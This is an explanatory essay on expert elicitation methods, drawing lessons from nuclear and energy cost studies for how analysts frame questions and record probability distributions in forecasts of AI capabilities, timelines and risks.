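# Expert elicitation for AI and other emerging computing technologies

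## What expert elicitation is and why it is used for AI

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining specialists' judgements of an uncertain quantity, usually as probability distributions. An engineer might give a range for the price of solar electricity in 2030 and state how likely each part of the range is. A security researcher might estimate the chance that a novice with an AI model completes a particular step of a cyberattack. Governments and companies use expert elicitation when they have to make a decision before anyone can measure the answer. Granger Morgan, who has run many such studies, warned in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating it as a low-cost alternative to doing the science.

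The probabilities are subjective, meaning that each one measures how strongly a particular person believes something, given all the evidence that person has. An expert can therefore assign a probability to an event that has never happened. An expert's probabilities must still obey the laws of probability, so the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. When identical events repeat many times, the expert's probability should approach the observed frequency.

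### A drive to the airport

Morgan illustrates the procedure by asking an imaginary colleague, who has often driven to the airport at midday, how long the drive would take now. He first fixes the conditions as normal traffic, no major accidents and no ice storm. Then he asks for the longest time the colleague could expect, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and decides that it could take 65 even in normal traffic, so he raises his maximum. For the minimum, he calculates that 30 miles at 60 miles an hour takes half an hour, remembers that he sometimes drives a little faster, and settles on 25 to 30 minutes. They then consider the times in between, and the colleague gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and 0.65 that it takes more than 40. Morgan asks for the best estimate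 last because people who begin with a single figure tend to stay too close to it.

Each answer gives a point on a probability distribution. A percentile is the value below which the quantity falls with a given probability, so 60 minutes is the colleague's 98th percentile and 40 minutes is his 35th. His median, the 50th percentile, is between 40 and 60 minutes.

The 45-minute maximum in his first answer ruled out a drive he had actually made. This is overconfidence, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, and it is the main failing that elicitation procedures try to correct. Analysts judge it by calibration, which means that about 90% of the claims to which a person gives a 90% probability should prove true. Morgan summarises 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, by the share of true values that fell outside the ranges people gave. That share should have been 2%, and the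 results led him to call overconfidence ubiquitous. Even physicists' recommended margin of error around the speed of light excluded, for more than two decades, the best value now available. A good protocol reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

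A pollster studying the same drive would ask a hundred commuters whether they agree that it usually takes less than an hour, and would publish the share who agree. That share measures how opinion divides, but it is easy to misread as a probability. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is a survey of this sort. It asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures for AI developers, and 70% to 91% of them, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Those percentages are not the probability that incident reporting would prevent harm. Pollsters also want a representative sample, whereas Morgan picks experts to cover every major school of thought in a field, including those with few members.

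A forecasting tournament collects predictions from anyone who enters and scores them once the outcome is known. Forecasters think carefully because they expect to be scored, whereas in an elicitation the interviewer's questions prompt that care. Scoring works well when the answer comes soon. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that forecasting platforms are well calibrated on well-specified short-term questions but much weaker on distant ones. In 2020, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) was about 2070. By early 2026 it was about 2033. Neither date has arrived, so scoring could not show the forecasters which was more accurate.

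Trend extrapolation projects from past data instead of asking experts. It works while the future resembles the past. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, describes how the cost of sugarcane ethanol in Brazil fell much faster after 1985 than before, so a projection from the earlier years would have been too pessimistic. Carbon capture has been deployed so little that there is hardly any past data to project from.

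These methods overlap. Experts look at trends before they answer, and the large surveys of AI researchers ask for probabilities and dates. But a questionnaire sent to thousands of people has no interviewer to question an estimate, for example by asking whether similar things have taken longer in the past.

### From hurricanes to solar panels

In the 1950s researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous answers over several rounds. Analysts began eliciting full probability distributions in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly for decisions about rare and extreme events. One such decision was whether to try to weaken hurricanes. Project STORMFURY, a US research programme that ran from 1962 to 1983, tested whether aircraft could do this by seeding storms with silver iodide. The seeding was meant to stimulate rising air outside the eyewall, so that a new, wider eyewall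 would form with slower winds. According to the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and winds dropped by 10% to 30% on four of those days. Hurricanes also weaken naturally, so eight days of trials could not establish whether seeding worked, but someone would still have to decide whether to seed the next storm that approached a city. In 1972 Ronald Howard and colleagues applied decision analysis to that choice, using probabilities for how seeding would affect the winds.

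Nuclear regulators had a similar difficulty, since no commercial reactor had yet suffered a core melt. In March 1972, Stephen Hanauer of the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about a study of how likely such accidents were. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and add them up. He used fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Where operating data ran out, the team relied on experts' estimates. The Reactor Safety Study came out in 1975 and drew such fierce criticism that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disavowed its executive summary. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011),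 a major reactor accident rescued the work from irrelevance.

Criticism also improved the way analysts question experts. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a later nuclear safety study whose organisers first relied mainly on their own staff. Peer reviewers objected strongly. The organisers then repeated the elicitation, this time training the experts in judging probabilities, helping them break hard questions into parts, interviewing them individually and documenting the results. About 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories gave roughly 1,000 probability distributions, and the reviewers were much happier.

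Energy researchers began using the method in earnest around 2007. Over the next decade, groups at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts, Carnegie Mellon and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei in Milan, among others, produced more than two dozen studies of solar, nuclear and wind power, biofuels, carbon capture and electric vehicles to help guide public research budgets. A ministry with a fixed solar budget has to divide it between, for example, better cells and better inverters (the devices that turn a panel's output into usable current), and past prices are little help with that. Researchers can instead ask experts what they expect the money to achieve. The Harvard team asked its solar experts about future costs under different levels of public research funding, from $143 million to about $4.1 billion. The difference between an expert's answers at two funding levels is an estimate of how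 much the extra money would reduce costs. Other analysts used such answers in models of the whole economy to compare spending on different technologies.

### The seven steps of an energy protocol

The written plan of an elicitation is its protocol. Verdolini and colleagues divide the work of an energy study into seven steps:

1. The analysts define the objective. They may want to know how far a technology could improve, or they may have a particular funding decision in view.
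2. They choose a mode, which can be interviews in person, an online form, post or a mixture. They also decide whether the experts will talk to one another.
3. They identify the experts, looking for a spread of sectors and regions. For some technologies, people in companies, universities and government give systematically different estimates.
4. They structure the elicitation. This means choosing the exact quantity, the target year, the form in which experts will record their uncertainty, and the conditioning variables, which are the assumptions experts must make before answering, such as a research budget or a carbon tax. Background papers and training materials also belong to this step.
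5. They pilot the questions on a few people from the field and rewrite whatever causes confusion.
6. They carry out the elicitation and process the answers.
7. They analyse and present the results, either expert by expert or merged into one distribution.

Little of this is specific to energy. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes a procedure that also has seven steps, assembled from several older protocols.

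A study can most easily go wrong at the fourth step. The quantity being estimated has to pass what decision analysts call the clarity test, meaning that once the target year arrives, everyone must be able to agree on what the value turned out to be. The cost of a solar module in 2030 passes fairly easily. If the analysts specify every conditioning variable, the questions multiply until the experts run out of time, but if they specify none, each expert has to average implicitly over all possible futures, and the answers become closer to guesses.

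### Why AI analysts took the method up

There is no historical record of the most severe harms that people fear from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, finds the other sources of evidence inadequate. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks on which developers score AI systems, can show that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Incident databases rarely note whether AI played a part. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, it also gets harder to know how often they would have succeeded without it. Expert judgement fills the gap between what evaluators can measure and what a risk estimate needs. Jackson and colleagues are uneasy about the growing reliance on elicitation, which they regard as partly compensation for weak evaluations.

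In 2025, Murray and colleagues published a method close to Rasmussen's, naming the Reactor Safety Study as an inspiration. Analysts break an attack into steps, and experts estimate how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change the chance of success at each one. A simulation then combines these estimates into a range for the yearly damage. An important difference is that engineers could largely list the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system that millions of people use for their own purposes.

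Morgan's work suggests a deeper objection, that knowing a subject well does not guarantee any ability to predict it. He advises more doubt as questions move from natural science towards human behaviour. AI misuse depends on the behaviour of attackers, defenders and the companies between them. An expert in malware may understand in detail how an attack works and still have no basis for estimating how many people will attempt one. The argument for asking experts anyway is that companies keep releasing models, so decisions about them cannot wait. Someone who declines to state a probability still acts on an implicit one, which others cannot inspect.

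Another reason is that AI changes quickly. Sarma and colleagues point out that four leading laboratories each released a major new model between 17 November and 11 December 2025. The annual International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year, and leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Unlike a fitted trend, experts can take account of results that nobody has written up yet. Their views also change quickly. In surveys of AI researchers held a year apart, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. This might mean that the researchers were learning fast, or that their answers never had much basis.

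The third reason is legal. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify, using methods that are at least state of the art. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far, and may give that estimate as a probability distribution. The chapter includes expert panels among its suggested sources of information. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirements on risk modelling and estimation a major advance over companies' previous practice. California's SB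 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

None of these rules comes with a method. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, and the Commission accepts purely verbal estimates, giving "unlikely" as an example. Morgan reports that when members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they would call "likely" differed between members by a factor of about 10,000. Two companies could both report that a catastrophe is unlikely and mean very different probabilities, and a regulator would have no way to tell.

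Energy researchers have spent years developing protocols for eliciting numerical estimates instead of verbal ones, and AI analysts can borrow them. It is unclear, though, whether methods built to forecast the cost of solar panels and wind turbines work for AI. A forecast of solar panel prices can be compared with decades of earlier prices and checked against the actual price in the target year. AI analysts often have neither, and the system they are studying may be obsolete before the interviews are finished. Quantum computing falls in between, because engineers can measure the hardware but most of its uses are still in the future.

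## Choosing the quantity experts are asked to estimate

"What will solar power cost in 2030?" fails the clarity test, because people could still disagree about the answer after 2030. One engineer could reasonably give the price of panels and another the price of electricity. Energy analysts often use the levelised cost of electricity, which is the lifetime cost of a power plant divided by the energy it produces, but this still depends on the weather. When Verdolini and colleagues compared several solar studies, they assumed that panels produce 12% of what they would produce at full power all year. At a sunnier site, where the figure is 18.5%, electricity from the same panels would cost about 35% less.

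A version that passes might be: "According to a data series that we name today, what will be the average levelised cost of electricity from solar farms that open in Spain in 2030, in 2010 US dollars per kilowatt-hour and excluding grid integration?" The wording is clumsy, but anyone can look up the answer in 2031.

Analysts who don't specify the quantity precisely have trouble interpreting the answers. The Harvard team's solar experts gave widely varying costs even for 2010, which was practically the present. Verdolini and colleagues attribute this partly to geography. An analyst cannot tell how much of the variation comes from disagreement about solar power and how much comes from experts picturing different plants.

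### Rewriting a question about AI

"When will AI be as capable as people?" is a poor question to ask experts because it leaves the goal undefined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, defined the goal as high-level machine intelligence, reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider whether machines could do the work, whether or not anyone used them for it. This definition is an improvement, but nobody could check whether it had been met, because there is no list of every task and a sceptic could always think of another.

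Numerical thresholds help make a quantity measurable, at least in principle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two thresholds. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It also has to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In practice, nobody is going to test AI systems in every office occupation, and a footnote on the same page gives a different threshold, the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

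The institute therefore reworded the question so that a vote could settle it. It asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system existed. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments).

The drawback is that each expert is now forecasting other people's opinions. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be rapid by 2030, and expects 80% of the panel to call it rapid if it is and 15% to call it rapid if it is not. The expert should then predict that 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, of the panel will call it rapid, which is more than twice the expert's own probability. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the project's launch post, the LEAP organisers' report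 first gave the result of a question of this kind as a plain probability of rapid progress. After a critic objected, they changed it to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

A small group of named judges could also resolve the question. Many entries in *Long list of AI questions* depend on a "resolution council" to give a subjective verdict when the time comes. Experts would still have to guess how the judges will think, but they could at least find out who the judges are.

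The alternative is to ask about something that somebody already measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives software tasks to AI systems and records how long the same tasks take human experts. A model's 80% time horizon is the length, in human time, of the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time. "What will be the longest 80% time horizon that METR has reported by 31 December 2026?" passes the clarity test, and LEAP's panellists answered a very similar question. However, it is much narrower than the question about matching people, because it covers only software and not fields such as nursing or law.

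A few words can change which event experts are asked to forecast, or leave the event unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) concerns an AI system "operating independently" whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof that a mathematician and an AI system found together could count under the first wording but not the second, so the two sets of forecasts are about different events. People would also disagree about what counts as "substantially" assisting. A better question would name the evidence that settles it, such as a proof that passes a computer checker, along with published logs of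 what the human users told the system.

### Whole systems or components

Analysts must decide how broad a quantity to ask about. Energy studies have asked about quantities ranging from the concentration of the chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide in a capture plant, through the plant's capital cost, to levelised cost. A ministry wants the levelised cost because it can compare that across technologies, but few people can estimate it well. A materials scientist who knows how thin a solar cell can get may have no view on interest rates or land prices, while an energy economist may know about those but nothing about cells.

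Asking about components separately lets each expert answer within their own field. The Harvard solar study asked separately about the cost and lifetime of modules and inverters, while the Milan group asked directly for the levelised cost. Most energy studies broke costs into parts. This takes longer, because estimating four components at three percentiles under three research budgets requires 36 numbers from each expert for a single target year. Analysts must also recombine the estimates, which requires knowing whether the components are correlated. If a boom in demand would make both modules and inverters cheap, a calculation that treats them as independent will produce too narrow a range for the overall cost.

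For energy, though, anyone who knows the cost and lifetimes of the modules and inverters, the amount of sunshine and the interest rate can compute the levelised cost. Grace and colleagues asked about components of AI, in the form of 39 tasks such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch, and received about 250 estimates for each. An AI researcher is a reasonable person to ask about these tasks, but no formula combines the 39 dates into the date when machines can do everything.

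Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came closer to a common unit. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly automate. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. A percentage of all paid work would be a useful counterpart to cost per kilowatt-hour if anyone could measure it, but nobody could do so even for 2018, so the 21.5% is itself an unchecked estimate. The respondents were also experts on AI, with no special knowledge of what the rest of the workforce does.

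### Target years and research budgets

Energy studies have set target years between 2020 and 2050. The choice of year affects who can answer sensibly, because an engineer can base a near-term estimate on plants now being designed but must imagine new ones for 2050. A couple of studies asked the same experts about two years, so that experts whose answers were inconsistent had to reconsider them.

The experts also need to know what to assume about the world before that year. Of the studies Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, 21 stated a public research budget and five did not. To set the budgets, some analysts worked out how many laboratories could use the money, some took current spending as given, and some asked each expert to recommend a sum.

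A larger budget made little difference to the experts' answers. Verdolini and colleagues cite an analysis by Nemet and others in which moving from a low to a high budget cut the median cost estimate by roughly 4% for solar power, 2% for bioenergy, and 1% for nuclear power and biofuels. These reductions were small compared with the experts' uncertainty. Larger budgets did not consistently narrow the ranges of the estimates, and sometimes widened them, but they did lower the worst-case estimates, which may matter more to a government than the median.

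The analysis sorted budgets into categories that covered very different sums, so the 4% does not measure the value of solar research. The Harvard team's high solar budget was about $4.1 billion, while the Milan group's was $342 million, less than Harvard's middle one. The percentages therefore cannot show what an extra dollar buys, or whether a dollar does more for solar power than for nuclear. The studies are also of limited help to a minister who has to cut spending, because only four considered drastic reductions.

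If a question doesn't specify the research budget, experts who agree about a technology can give different answers. Suppose two experts agree that a module will cost $1.00 under a low budget and $0.80 under a high one, but one thinks the high budget has an 80% chance and the other 20%. If each averages over the two budgets, they will answer $0.84 and $0.96. The analyst will then record a disagreement about the technology, when the experts disagree only about the politics of the budget.

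### What AI has in place of a research budget

Governments fund little of the research behind the leading AI systems, so a forecast of AI needs assumptions about factors other than public funding. The obvious candidates are how much computing power developers can buy and what governments will let them do with it.

Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would want to. Respondents therefore didn't have to predict whether anyone would pay for it, but they still had to guess how well resourced the best laboratory would be in 2040. For high-level machine intelligence, the researchers also asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those who expected a war over chip factories, for example, were supposed to set that aside.

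Grace and colleagues' nearest equivalent to the energy studies' budgets was a question about the past. Respondents imagined that only half as much of an input had been available over the previous decade and estimated how much AI progress would have slowed. The five inputs were researcher effort, funding, training data, better algorithms and the falling cost of computing. For computing, halving meant half the fall on a logarithmic scale, so if it had become 100 times cheaper, respondents imagined it had become only 10 times cheaper. They thought this would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. But far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question. The question also cannot replace a forecast under stated future conditions, because what limited AI progress in 2015 may not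 be what limits it in 2030.

Other forecasts are conditional on the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicts 1.65 million deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. That difference is much larger than the 4% for solar budgets, but a minister can change a research budget, whereas nobody can order rapid AI progress. Forecasts like these help a health ministry plan for different futures but do little to help a government decide whether to restrict chip sales. For that decision, experts would have to forecast outcomes with and without the restriction.

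Benchmarks give AI analysts something definite to forecast, but they go out of date. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still running. An AI question can lose most of its value before analysts finish collecting the answers, whereas a solar forecast for 2030 takes years to go out of date. A time horizon has no built-in maximum, unlike a score out of 100%, but someone has to keep devising longer tasks to measure it.

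General-purpose systems are also hard to summarise in a single number. A solar panel makes electricity, so cost per kilowatt-hour captures most of what a buyer cares about. An AI model writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts, and it can improve at one of these much faster than at another. Combining these tasks into one number means deciding how much weight to give each, a judgement the experts haven't made.

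### Tasks or occupations

The surveys by Grace and colleagues show how much the choice of quantity can affect forecasts. They asked when machines could do every task, and also when machines could do every occupation, which the surveys called full automation of labour. The definitions are nearly the same, and both require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. But the combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of reaching the tasks milestone by 2047 and of reaching the occupations milestone by 2116.

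The forecasts for AI performing every task and for full automation of labour are 69 years apart. The 2016 round, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a large gap, with every task about 45 years away and full automation of labour 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks included the condition about disruption to science, so fear of disruption might explain part of the difference. People who answered about occupations had also just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of particular workers may make full automation seem more distant. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks",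 or may have thought about when employers would replace staff, despite the instruction not to.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the number of years. The other half received intervals, usually of 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents supplied years and 34 years away when they supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted both halves equally because nobody knows which format is more accurate.

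Researchers gave inconsistent estimates of the risk of human extinction when the question was worded in two ways. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10% and their mean was 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

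The surveys still have value despite these effects. In every version, the researchers expect great changes within the lifetime of people now living or their children, and the 69-year gap is useful evidence of how tentative their dates are. But quoting 2047 without 2116 leaves out half the result. An interviewer could put both questions to the same expert and ask why the answers differ. Energy analysts do this when they ask about two target years, or ask first for costs at given probabilities and then for probabilities at given costs.

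Narrower questions seem to produce more stable estimates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for individual tasks moved by one year on average, while the date for all tasks moved by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48. Part of this difference arises because most of the individual tasks were forecast to be only a few years away, so their dates had less room to move. But respondents also have less to imagine when asked about folding laundry than when asked about every occupation.

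### Test questions written for people

Researchers at the OECD made the question concrete in a different way. Their AI and the Future of Skills project was meant to show education ministries how AI compared with human abilities, but existing benchmarks measured narrow tasks and often allowed no comparison with people. So, as Baret, Révai and colleagues describe, the researchers took tests written for people and asked computer scientists whether AI could answer each question. In the 2016 pilot, the experts spent two days together working through the 113 questions of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, and also judged what AI would be able to answer five years later.

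Even when a test question has an answer key, asking experts "could AI answer this?" can fail the clarity test. An expert might have in mind a system already on sale, or one that a laboratory could build for that single question with a year's work. Baret and colleagues found that much of the work was getting experts to understand the task in the same way. Discussion helped, and experts often said in meetings that they would now judge differently. A clause like Grace and colleagues' rule about the best-resourced laboratory and a year's work would have prevented some of this confusion.

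In later rounds the experts filled in a survey on their own, saw the group's results and met online for three hours. Some disagreement remained in their ratings, but when the organisers invited them to revise, none did. Baret and colleagues think this was because the meeting had already given the experts a chance to explain themselves and rating so many questions had taken a long time. The ratings therefore reflected what the experts thought before they talked, and the organisers had to add the group's view from the discussion. They could still draw an overall assessment from each group.

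That agreement is weaker than one might hope, since most of the work concerned what AI could do at the time, which Baret and colleagues point out should be knowable. But the facts were scattered through technical papers, and sometimes only one or two people in the room knew of the system that mattered. When an AI model can take a test, it makes more sense to give it the test than to ask experts how it would do. Expert judgement is more useful for tasks that nobody can easily run, such as the practical ones in the project's later occupational tests, some of which need a robot.

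### Asking about design instead of cost

Energy researchers have also found a way to avoid asking for the uncertain quantity, starting from a technology's learning rate, which is the percentage by which its cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If cost follows C = C₀(x/x₀)ᵇ, where x is cumulative production and C₀ is the cost when production stood at x₀, then the learning rate is 1 − 2ᵇ. With b at −0.32, it is about 20%. Small differences in the rate compound, so after ten doublings a technology with a 20% rate costs 11% of what it did at the start, while one with a 10% rate costs 35%.

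Analysts need a history of production to measure a learning rate, and new technologies have none. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, is one of these, so earlier researchers borrowed rates from other low-carbon technologies. Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2023) warn in *Projecting future costs of direct air capture for deep decarbonization* that this can badly over- or underestimate costs, because learning rates differ so much between technologies.

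*Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (2024) divides a plant into components and uses expert interviews to assess the design complexity of each one and its need for customisation. Design complexity reflects how many intricate parts a component has and how much they depend on one another. The need for customisation is how far engineers must adapt it to each site or customer. Costs have fallen fast for solar panels, which are simple and nearly identical everywhere, but they rose for nuclear plants in the United States, which are complex and were adapted to each site. Sievert and colleagues match each component to mature technologies with similar features and use the learning rates those technologies showed. A simulation then draws many combinations of rates and adds up the costs. Once the world can capture a billion tonnes a year, the central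 estimates for three kinds of plant run from $341 to $374 a tonne, and the widest 90% range runs from $230 to $835.

In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) ask experts to rate a technology's design features instead of estimating its cost. They argue that experts judge design features reliably but predict the costs of young technologies poorly. They also report that when Sievert and colleagues applied the method to concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, whose costs are now known, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but a wide enough range will overlap with almost anything, and three technologies is a small sample. People rating solar panels today also already know how cheap they became, unlike raters in 1990.

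For geothermal power, asking experts to forecast costs and asking them to rate the technology's characteristics led to very different conclusions. The International Energy Agency used expert elicitation to project that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Mueller and colleagues instead asked 11 experts to rate the complexity and customisation needs of two new kinds of geothermal plant, and the experts rated both as more complex than existing plants and only slightly less in need of customisation. Existing plants have become more expensive worldwide as companies built more of them, with a learning rate of about −20%. Mueller and colleagues therefore doubt that the new plants will bring rapid cost falls across the world, although they think parts of the United States could do much better. By 2035 it should be clear which conclusion was closer. Two of the three researchers helped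 to invent the rating method, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

An AI equivalent would start from features of a task that a specialist can judge now, such as how quickly a computer can check an answer, how much example work exists to train on, how long the task takes a person and whether it involves manual work. Analysts would then look up how fast AI systems had improved at older tasks with similar features, perhaps for each doubling of the computing power used in training. Programming would rate well on most of these features, because programmers have published a great deal of code and can test a program by running it, while wiring a house would rate badly. Murray and colleagues' model of AI-assisted cyberattacks takes a partly similar approach by tying experts' estimates to benchmark scores, but the experts still supply the probabilities.

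Analysts could test the idea on Grace and colleagues' 39 tasks by rating the tasks, predicting the order in which AI systems would learn to do them, and comparing that with the actual order. The result could be unreliable because the tasks are not separate cases in the way that energy technologies are. Solar cells and wind turbines mostly get cheaper through their own production, whereas one new AI model can improve at dozens of tasks at once. Developers also change how they train models, so a feature that slowed progress under one method may not matter under the next. Even if the method worked, it would only estimate when AI could do something. How many people would then use that ability to cause harm depends on their motives and opportunities, for which there are no measured learning rates.

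## Turning a judgement into a probability distribution

An engineer who knows exactly which cost to estimate must still express how unsure she is. In principle, she needs a curve that gives a probability to every possible value. People don't have such a complete curve in mind, so analysts ask for a few points on it and draw the rest.

### Fixed percentiles or fixed values

Analysts can fix the percentiles and ask experts for values, or fix the values and ask for probabilities. For the cost of a solar module in 2030, they could ask which costs have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of proving too high, or they could ask for the chance that a module will cost less than 50 cents a watt. Morgan's colleague gave a probability for a fixed value when he put the chance of reaching the airport within 60 minutes at 0.98. In the energy studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, 46% used only percentiles,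 36% used only probabilities and 18% used both.

Each method tends to produce a different error. People who supply values for percentiles tend to give ranges that are too narrow. People who supply probabilities tend to take the analyst's values as a hint about what is reasonable. If the analyst asks about 40, 50 and 60 cents, an expert may hesitate to put much probability outside that span. Even if the expert does, the answer gives little information about the extremes, because a 20% chance of a cost below 40 cents could mean that the expert is imagining 35 cents or 10 cents.

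Using both methods exposes contradictions. Suppose an expert names 60 cents as the 90th percentile and later gives a 25% chance that the cost will exceed 60 cents. The interviewer can point out the conflict and ask which answer the expert would keep. However, using both methods takes more time. The Milan group could do so for solar power because it asked for a single overall cost, whereas the Harvard team, which asked about separate components, used percentiles alone.

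Large AI surveys usually split the sample instead. Grace and colleagues did this, as the last section described, and so did *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public in which each respondent saw either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. Splitting the sample lets researchers measure how much the format changes the group's answers, but not whether any one person would have answered consistently in both formats.

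Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested two formats on 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the dollar-rouble exchange rate on 31 May 2024. In the percentile format, people gave the rate at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the band format, they divided 100% among five bands, from below 80 roubles to 95 or above. People's scores were more consistent over time with percentiles, where the correlation between the first and fifth surveys was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for the bands.

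Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest a reason. When the outcome is unsurprising, people who used bands get similar scores, which makes skill hard to see. When it is surprising, only poor forecasters who happened to bet everything on an extreme band can get a perfect score. Percentiles therefore look better for finding good forecasters, but this doesn't settle which format produces ranges of the right width, and ordinary people recruited online may not behave like engineers. Percentiles also confused some respondents. A few gave values that fell as the percentiles rose, and others seem to have drawn a bell curve, with small numbers at both ends and a large one in the middle. An interviewer would notice such answers, and an online form can reject them.

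The scale on which people mark their answers also matters. The yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks could plausibly vary by a factor of a hundred, so an analyst might offer a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the value by ten. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) suggests caution. The distributions that forecasters drew on a logarithmic scale probably looked sensible to them, but had long tails of high values when the researchers converted them to ordinary numbers. The skew grew as people forecast further ahead.

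This effect can be large. Suppose an expert draws a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on $100 million, with 5% of the probability below $10 million and 5% above $1 billion. In ordinary dollars, the curve peaks at about $14 million and has an average of about $266 million. The expert may believe neither figure, so the analyst should show the expert the converted curve before recording it.

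### The four-step question

With either method, the analyst chooses the probabilities or the values in advance. A four-step question leaves both to the expert:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The question is part of the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method in which experts also discuss their answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows that protocol to study AI-assisted cyberattacks, and represents each quantity by a most likely value and a confidence interval. The fourth step exists because people may find it easier to say how confident they are in a range they have just given than to come up with one that deserves exactly 90% confidence.

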